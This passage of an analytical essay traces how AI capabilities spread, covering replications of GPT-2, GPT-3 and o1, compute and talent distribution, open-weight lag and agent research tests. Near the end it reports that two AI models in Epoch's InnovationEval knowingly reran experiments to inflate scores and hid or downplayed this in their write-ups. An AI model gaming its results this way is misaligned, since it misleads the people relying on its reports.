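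These models match GPT-2's performance but are not copies of it, and they use training methods and datasets that others published after 2019. Nobody could have trained a model this good for $73 in 2019, and without seven years of open research the price might have fallen much less. The Brown students contributed to that research with their dataset, OpenWebText, which attracted new interest four years later when chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

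### GPT-3 and the price of copying

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, so an undergraduate with free computing credits could no longer reproduce it. It could attempt a new task when given a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API, where users sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's output.

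Ben Cottier examined nine language models in detail, including GPT-3, for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. The study took about 500 hours, mostly in 2022, and he interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Nobody completed an explicit replication and shared the weights until Meta did so with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication, and researchers had to apply for access. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, and only just met Cottier's somewhat arbitrary threshold for an equally good model.

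Cottier's estimates for the two models are below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Copying GPT-3 cost roughly a seventh as much as the original work when comparing final training runs, and an eighth as much when including experiments. Having GPT-3 as a guide explains only part of the saving. Meta also used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient, and other groups had since released software for training very large models. The GPT-3 paper itself contributed some of the saving. Cottier estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters of such a model saves a copier about 8%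 of the total computing cost (range 1% to 20%).

Access to computing power was the main obstacle in these cases, followed by expertise. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 in the two years after its publication came from machine-learning companies with more than $10 million, or from their partnerships with universities and state bodies. Money and skill could partly replace each other. With a total computing budget of about $2 million, a group would have needed the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, it could afford more failures, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough.

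A moderately funded propaganda group could have run a finished model even though it had no prospect of building one. Cottier calculated that somebody with the weights of BLOOM, a publicly downloadable model of similar size, could generate 150 million words in a day for $240 of computing. Setting this up would take one very good computer science graduate about three months. Producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in labour.

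The obstacles to reproducing a model depended on a group's funding. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that Leahy helped to found, began in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3, as its members recount in *EleutherAI* (2022). It had OpenAI's published settings and knew that the model worked. After well over a year, it produced a 20-billion-parameter model using computing that a cloud company had donated, but it never reached GPT-3's full size. Cottier thinks the lack of open training code delayed this project by about two months and Meta's by only about two weeks, because Meta had more people who could write their own code.

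Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and computers. Cottier concludes that they mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. The important information for them was that GPT-3 worked, which they could have learned from a convincing demonstration without a technical paper.

### Publicity and delay

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and open-source tools. OpenAI had tried to avoid this publicity. An employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper and deliberately made it big and dull, with many graphs and much interdisciplinary analysis. OpenAI published no blog post to introduce the paper and did not prominently display examples of the model's writing.

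It didn't work for long, because OpenAI also had a product to sell. The API opened to its first users in June 2020, and in mid-July they began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do. Google searches for the model peaked in the week of 19–25 July, nearly two months after the paper. The posts that attracted the most attention on Twitter showed GPT-3 writing working software. A careful reader of the paper could have known how capable the model was, but many people apparently needed to see it. A developer that withholds its methods and weights but demonstrates the product to customers may therefore still give its best-equipped rivals the information they lack, which is how capable the model is.

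Developers can also slow the spread of this knowledge by delaying publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for about nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but doesn't estimate by how much.

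The OpenAI employee was less impressed, telling Shevlane that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The employee also described the fear that another group would publish first while OpenAI waited. That fear was reasonable only if rivals were close to the same result, so it matters how close they were.

### How much time did the GPT-3 paper save?

A reader of Cottier's study objected that it mostly measured how long others took to build similar models, while somebody deciding whether to publish needs to know how much sooner others built them because of the publication.

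The time between a paper and its reproduction can differ greatly from the time the paper saved. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The paper saved DeepMind no time if it would have finished on the same date anyway, but a year if it would otherwise have spent another year on different research.

The 23-month gap between GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B is also hard to interpret. Meta's project took about 11 weeks, including a month of training, so Meta was not trying to copy GPT-3 for most of that time. The gap partly reflects the difficulty and falling price of the work, but also how few organisations with enough money wanted to make and share a copy. An attacker with the same resources and a stronger motive might have started much sooner.

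Cottier estimates that without the relevant papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, which describe how performance improves with more computing, data and parameters. His 90% interval is one to 18 months. He gives the same figures for how much knowledge of GPT-3 sped up work at Google and DeepMind, but says he could not tell whether any speed-up came from inside information, the paper or the excitement that followed.

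The evidence behind these figures is thin. Cottier also estimated how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than experts would have expected, by combining three rough methods:

- The average trend in computing used for training implied that a model of GPT-3's size would arrive 25 months later than it did. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- Some models use about ten times as much computing as the average for their date. Allowing for this reduced the gap to two months, with a weight of 50%.
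- A researcher who had trained large models remarked that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This had a weight of 20%.

The weighted average is 11 months, but the first method alone gives more than two years and the second alone gives two months. Cottier chose the weights, and he acknowledges that the date when experts expected a model is not the same as the date when somebody would have built one.

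Accounts from inside the companies are also mixed. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had started to scale up language models soon after Irving arrived in October 2019, before the GPT-3 paper, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This suggests a fairly small effect on DeepMind. The other researcher's remark about a year suggests a larger one, and six months is in between.

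Cottier warns that many of his conclusions rest on arguments and intuition, with little hard evidence. Some of his smaller estimates are also inconsistent. He puts the time EleutherAI saved by copying GPT-3's hyperparameters at one month in the study's summary and at two weeks in the detailed account. Still, he asked the right question and gave a range, which hardly anybody else has done for a specific AI paper. The range also matters to the argument over whether rivals would have published anyway. If the true figure was one month, OpenAI gave rivals almost no advantage by publishing. Eighteen months would have been long enough for governments and companies to do some preparation, had they known they needed to.

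### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but published no technical paper explaining how to build it. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, disclosed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. It included graphs showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with more training and more time spent reasoning, and a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, with their false starts and corrections. OpenAI did not release the algorithm, data, reward system or weights, and it hid the full reasoning from users.

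The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online about ten weeks later. In January 2025 it published DeepSeek-R1, with the weights and a paper describing the method. R1 performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

DeepSeek could learn from the o1 announcement alone that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked and was worth more computing power. In its paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with being the first to get better results by lengthening the reasoning. The examples in the announcement also showed roughly what the finished model's output should look like, but the announcement did not reveal the training method. Outside researchers had speculated that o1 searched through trees of partial solutions, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well for it. It succeeded with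 a simpler method that rewarded the model for correct final answers, which a program could check, and for following a required format. In one experiment, this method raised a model's score on a competition from 15.6% to 71.0% without any worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

DeepSeek also had a head start, because it had described R1's reinforcement learning algorithm in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before o1. It might well have developed R1 without OpenAI's announcement, though perhaps somewhat later. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar method in the same week as R1. Both companies had seen o1 and knew which direction was promising, so these may not have been independent discoveries.

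OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web text used to train the underlying model could include some AI-generated material. If OpenAI was right, DeepSeek learned more from access to OpenAI's products than it could have from the announcement.

Once DeepSeek had published the method, much smaller groups could use it. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that they had reproduced the central effect in a number puzzle for about $30. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology did something similar with a larger model and 8,000 mathematics problems. Both groups started with open-weight models that another company had already trained at great expense, and they demonstrated the method on narrower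 tasks, so neither had rebuilt R1. Still, R1 had come four months after o1, while small academic teams got the technique working within days of R1. DeepSeek's paper and weights helped people who could not have worked out a method themselves, whereas the announcement of o1 had mainly helped companies with that ability.

### Missing cases

All of these dates come from groups that chose to disclose their work. By August 2019, before the Brown students published, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some laboratories kept quiet to respect OpenAI's caution or to avoid bad publicity. NVIDIA, for example, trained a model more than five times as large and released the code but not the weights. Gopher remained unpublished for a year after its training, so a count of public models in the autumn of 2021 would have missed what was probably the best model. According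 to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), several governments had also experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but OpenAI had little means of learning the results.

Failures are also missing from the record, which makes reproducing a model look easier than it was. Leahy published an evaluation of his disappointing model, and EleutherAI described what it had and hadn't achieved, but most people who spend a few months on a copy that doesn't work probably never mention it. If ten groups tried to rebuild a model and one succeeded, the public history might contain only the success. Unreported successes bias the record in the other direction, because they hide how many people had the knowledge. Nobody knows how many failures or successes went unreported, so there is no obvious way to correct for them.

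The most serious gap in these case histories is that OpenAI had announced all three models before anybody rebuilt them. The closest thing to an exception is the period before the GPT-3 paper. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training the model in October 2019, seven months before it published. No other group announced an equivalent in those months, which is consistent with rivals being at least some months behind. But OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, and anybody who took them seriously could have worked out that a much larger model was worth building.

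## Measures of where AI knowledge and computing power are held

The case histories cover a few groups that rebuilt a model and announced it publicly. As Shevlane and Dafoe argued, how many others could have rebuilt one depends on who has the chips, the experienced researchers and the unpublished methods. Several groups have since tried to measure how these resources are distributed, and they have measured chips much more successfully than people or methods.

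### Who owns AI chips and who uses them

The research group Epoch AI tracks purchases of AI chips and adds them up in "H100-equivalents", so that a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 at a standard type of arithmetic counts as two. On this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Ownership of hardware is a poor guide to who can train a model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent computing power from cloud companies, while Google rents much of its hardware to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

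| Developer | Central estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Only OpenAI has directly disclosed how its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew over time. For the other companies, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) infers capacity from spending, media reports and the size of known data centres, with some guesswork.

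The central estimates add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five developers would have 38% of the larger total or 51% of the smaller one. Epoch concludes that they probably had less than half. The rest includes hardware used to choose what people see on social media, hardware used by smaller AI companies, and a good deal that anyone with a credit card can rent.

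The figures by country are less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, based on customs records and domestic production data. An older Epoch AI count of known clusters (large groups of connected chips) put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15% in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese cluster figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

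Smuggling makes China's total even harder to estimate. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power. These counts are likely to miss computing power held by those with the most reason to hide it, so they are least reliable for hostile states, which are also the attackers most likely to need a large cluster.

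### Training a model and running one

Most wrongdoers don't need a large cluster, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training would take about 2.9 million chip-hours, or 1,350 chips running for three months. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $9 million.

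Most criminals could not afford $9 million, but many companies and any state could, and 1,350 chips is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI was using. But the $9 million covers only the final training run, by people who already know the right methods. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A group that lacks the right methods has to run more experiments to find them, so secrecy about methods makes training more expensive.

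Better methods can also replace a lot of hardware. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used roughly 120 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, according to an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5. Anyone judging by chip counts in July would have badly underestimated how soon a company with far fewer chips could catch up.

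Once a developer has published a model's weights, others need little computing power to use it. OpenAI designed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which costs a few dollars an hour to rent. Adapting a model also takes few resources. Some developers try to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous material, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed such measures by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. The concentration of chips therefore hardly limits who can use an open-weight model, although it does limit who can develop a leading one.

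### Researchers and unpublished methods

Counts of researchers are older and cruder than counts of chips. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2022, whom it treated as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

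By these measures, expertise has spread between countries and moved from universities to companies. But a count based on conference papers misses people who have stopped publishing, as researchers who join secretive companies may do. It also can't distinguish people who have trained a leading model from those who have only written about one.

Leading companies now publish much less about their methods. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. There is no measure of how much companies withhold, because nobody can count the papers they decide not to write.

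For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, so a rival could not have got the same result just by buying more chips.

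Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

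That is a claim about counterfactual possession, because it implies that other developers don't have these methods and would get them later, or not at all, without publication. It may well be true, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to redact the evidence even if it were false. Outsiders can't test the claim without knowing what rivals are keeping secret. METR itself saw only part of what Anthropic knows. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal systems, but that the design of its models remains off limits.

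Some knowledge gets out even when companies try to keep it secret. Researchers take their experience with them when they change employers, and companies compete hard to recruit them. Some people steal documents. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Methods that one company keeps secret can also become public when a rival publishes them. Bengio and colleagues note that closed developers often adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems inform open ones. Recruitment and espionage are realistic options for a state or a large company, but a small criminal group will mostly have to wait until someone publishes the research or releases the model weights.

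### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most useful measure for such a group may be how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the leading open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. It had earlier estimated three months. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues said the gap was less than a year and had been shrinking.

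The usual way to measure how far an open model is behind is to find the first closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind. The estimate is very uncertain because the interval around Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the upper end is above the central score of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model.

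A gap in months can also give a different impression from a gap in scores. The average difference on Epoch's index is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month gap doesn't show how long open developers would take to reach that score.

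*How far behind are open models?* makes the same distinction between measuring past gaps and predicting future ones. DeepSeek-R1 took 4.3 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview on one threshold. This is a clean measurement of a gap that has already closed, but it doesn't show how long open developers will need to match today's closed models. If other closed companies have sped up as much as Anthropic and open developers have not, the next gap will be longer.

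Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can be biased in either direction. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result, and since testers usually try more closed models than open ones, this can make the lag look too long. But developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, which may make open models look better than they are. According to FutureSearch, the US government's evaluators, using less public tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

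All of these estimates compare publicly available models. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. An outsider who measured the gap from released models would have missed them, and presumably similar models at other companies.

Dangerous abilities may also spread at a different rate from general ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability, compared with four months overall. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates the cyber lag at four to seven months.

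In biology the gap has at times been much smaller. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3, although it is more than six points behind o3 on Epoch's general index. Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The best models were all within five points of human experts' estimated score, so the test may have been too easy to separate them. Even so, a developer that relied on the general index would have overestimated how much its closed model could add to what people could already download.

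A company can refuse dangerous requests to its closed model, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts, but it can do none of this once people have the weights. An attacker may find a slightly weaker model that always answers more useful than a stronger one that refuses, so the practical gap between open and closed models can be smaller than the gap in their scores.

### Falling costs and the time to prepare

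*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, explains why an ability spreads even when the leaders stay ahead. As chips and training methods improve, the same money buys more performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two results: more people can afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and those who could already afford that level can reach a higher one (the "performance effect").

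Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. Somebody with a budget of B can afford it after

ln(C / B) / ln(r) years.

If C is $100 million and the cost falls by a factor of three each year, a group with $10 million has to wait 2.1 years, and a group with $1 million has to wait 4.2 years. This is the access effect. After two years, a company that still spends $100 million can afford the equivalent of nine times as much training, which is the performance effect.

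The leader's progress doesn't by itself cancel out the danger. If a model can write a computer virus that spreads through unpatched machines, the virus does the same damage even if a better model exists elsewhere, unless somebody uses the better model to patch the machines.

These waits also apply only to groups that have to train the model themselves. If one company that can afford the training publishes the weights of a model with the same ability six months after the closed leader develops it, the groups with $10 million and $1 million both get the ability after six months. For most potential attackers, the price of training matters less than whether at least one capable developer keeps publishing its weights.

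Open releases therefore shorten Toner's adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare. The measured lags suggest a buffer of roughly four to eight months for abilities that open-weight models acquire at about their usual pace. The buffer could be longer if a company has the ability internally before anyone outside knows. But defenders can't use the extra time unless the company tells them, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The buffer may also be longer against attackers who need specialised equipment or skill as well as the model.

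A few months may be enough to write and distribute a patch for one program, but it is very little time for a hospital to replace old equipment or for a bank to stop identifying customers by voice. Those defenders need to start before the ability appears.

### Learning from rivals and renting chips abroad

Companies with less knowledge or hardware can partly make up for it by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reports that distillation improved an open model with 32 billion parameters more than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. A copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on a mathematics competition, while a copy trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 72.6%.

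A developer can keep its methods secret and still pass on much of the resulting ability through its product. Hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, makes that ability harder to copy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It is unclear how much this contributed to the companies' own models, since they also have capable researchers and have published methods of their own.

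How to interpret the open-weight lag depends on how much open developers rely on distilling closed models. If they could have reached the same level without closed models to learn from, a lag of four months is a fair estimate of how soon they would have had the ability anyway. If they rely heavily on distillation, they might have needed much longer. The lag would then mainly measure how quickly they can copy a product after its release, and keeping the product from the public would delay them more than the lag suggests.

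Companies can also use chips in other countries through cloud services. Epoch AI excludes foreign cloud services from its smuggling estimate and notes that US rules at the time generally allowed Chinese customers to use them, with some restrictions. A Chinese company could therefore train on Nvidia chips abroad without importing any, and those chips would not appear in the national figures for China.

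The United States has since restricted this arrangement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely.

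Moonshot's estimate is a forecast from a company that would like the rule to fail, and the rule is too new to have had a measurable effect. If the forecast is about right, the rule would affect people well beyond China, because people all over the world download Moonshot's weights. Attackers who depend on open models would have to wait longer for better ones, and so would defenders who can't afford closed models or don't want to send them confidential code. But the rule cannot take back weights that people already have, and because it is aimed at large users, it would not stop a fraudster from renting eight chips to run last year's model.

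### Different knowledge in different parts of the field

Treating the mainstream AI research field as a single body, as Shevlane and Dafoe did, was already a simplification in 2019. It is now misleading, because closed companies have unreleased models, methods they no longer publish and records of how millions of people use their products. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that training directly on feedback from users of coding tools is the first clear technical area where closed companies could dominate.

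Open-weight developers know how to train good models with much less hardware, and many of them publish both the models and the methods. Their work depends on funding as well as skill. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight companies to have funding difficulties first, which would affect their models three to nine months later. Universities and nonprofit laboratories have even fewer chips, but they can make progress on problems that don't need many. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training data.

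An attacker's chance of getting a method without a particular paper therefore depends on which of these groups already has it. If a university withheld a new way to clean training data, an open-weight developer might well publish something similar within months. If Anthropic published the evidence it removed from METR's assessment, other developers might learn something that no open-weight company or university was close to finding. Only Anthropic's competitors could say whether they already knew it.

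## Experiments on using a known method and inventing one

Counts of chips and researchers indicate who could attempt a piece of research, but not who would have thought of it. Shevlane and Dafoe claimed that many people could rebuild a system from a paper but few outsiders could have come up with the idea. They had no experiment to support this claim. An experiment would have been hard to run in 2019 because experimenters can't make researchers forget a paper they have read.

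AI agents have made such experiments possible. An agent is a model that can plan work, write code and run it over many steps with little supervision. A model's training data end at a known date, so researchers can give it a problem that was first solved after that date, cut off its internet access and see whether it finds a solution. They can also give it the published solution and see whether the model can use it. Attackers have agents too, so these tests give some idea of how much research a person with little training could now do with an agent.

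### Rebuilding published work

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, was an early test of how well agents can follow a paper. The agents had to reproduce the main results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, writing their own code without seeing the original. Starace's team worked with the papers' authors to break the task into 8,316 small requirements, each graded as met or unmet. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

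Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now reproduce published research far better than they could two years earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

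These improvements weaken a compromise that developers have used, which is to publish a paper but keep the code private. An agent that can write working code from a paper gives less skilled people the kind of help that the Brown University students got from Grover's code.

### A hidden method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested invention using a recent idea that leading models had not seen. The idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the evaluation.

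Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, or one chip running for about four months, and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Any new technique that improved the scores as much as SDPO would have been a success.

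The percentages below are shares of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, so 100% would mean an equally large improvement.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5, in a separate experiment | Had the paper's text | Fell short of SDPO |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently remembered it from training | Beat Sol and Fable 5 but fell short of SDPO |
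| Claude Fable 5.1 | Apparently remembered it from training | Beat Sol and Fable 5 but fell short of SDPO |

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its technique made training much slower. The 15% figure compares scores at similar running times and excludes improvements that broke the task's rules. Owen and Bye think Sol achieved even this gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. The 2% figure for Fable 5 comes from Owen's (2026) full report of the same name.

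Both models exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of a model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers caught this because they could check the work. A fraudster who used an agent because they lacked expertise might not be able to, and might waste months on a technique that did nothing.

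At face value, the test supports Shevlane and Dafoe's distinction. The two models that had not seen the paper made almost no progress, and those that remembered it did better. The paper's contribution is the difference between what the same model achieves with and without it, which is a laboratory measure of counterfactual possession. Even the models that knew about SDPO failed to match it, which suggests that they needed more than the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Astra built its technique from a partial version of SDPO, without crediting it.

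But Epoch's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about SDPO. Astra and Fable 5.1 were newer models, and might have done better than Sol and Fable 5 without that knowledge. Remembering a paper from training is also different from having it open. The fairest comparison is between Fable 5 with and without the paper, because the model is the same, but one model and one paper can't support a general estimate. Kirgis and colleagues add that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Its 2% may therefore reflect those restrictions more than what such a model could do for a developer who had not imposed them.

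The test also had no human comparison. Epoch chose SDPO because its inventors had succeeded, and other research teams with the same time and equipment might well have failed. The test is decent evidence that Sol and Fable 5 would not have produced an equivalent technique within their budgets, but poor evidence about whether another laboratory would have.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) had used a similar design with five award-level conference papers. It kept each paper's data, tests and comparison methods but removed its proposed method. An agent running the older GPT-5 beat the comparison methods in one of 15 evaluations.

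*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a single agent that worked first without access to the research literature and then with it. Overall, the agent improved a model's accuracy by 26.9 percentage points. Most of this came from its first successful change, which added a standard component. About two-thirds of the later gains came from adjusting settings before it had the literature, and about a quarter came from ideas it took from papers afterwards. In one respect, that quarter probably understates the value of the papers, since the agent had already made the easy improvements by the time it could read them. The results also mean that an agent can make large improvements with textbook knowledge.

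### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues went further than Epoch by testing research with no single score to improve. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables have changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

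Unlike Epoch's models, these agents could use the open web. Their access better matches what would happen if a research group withheld a paper, because everybody else's work would stay public.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few signals failed.

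Abandoning promising ideas too soon hurt the agents more than a lack of ideas did. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, and the persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark. But the persona agent, which had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours trying three methods, settled on one after five hours. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. AI reviewers then told the agents repeatedly that their drafts weren't good enough. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

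Somebody can have the original insight and still not make the discovery. They may have no reason to prefer the right approach to five others, so they drop it when the first experiment goes badly. A published paper gives them that reason, so it can help even people who had already thought of the idea, much as news of GPT-3's success helped companies that already knew how to build large models. Still, Fable 5.1's failure with SDPO shows that knowing an approach works isn't always enough to persist with it.

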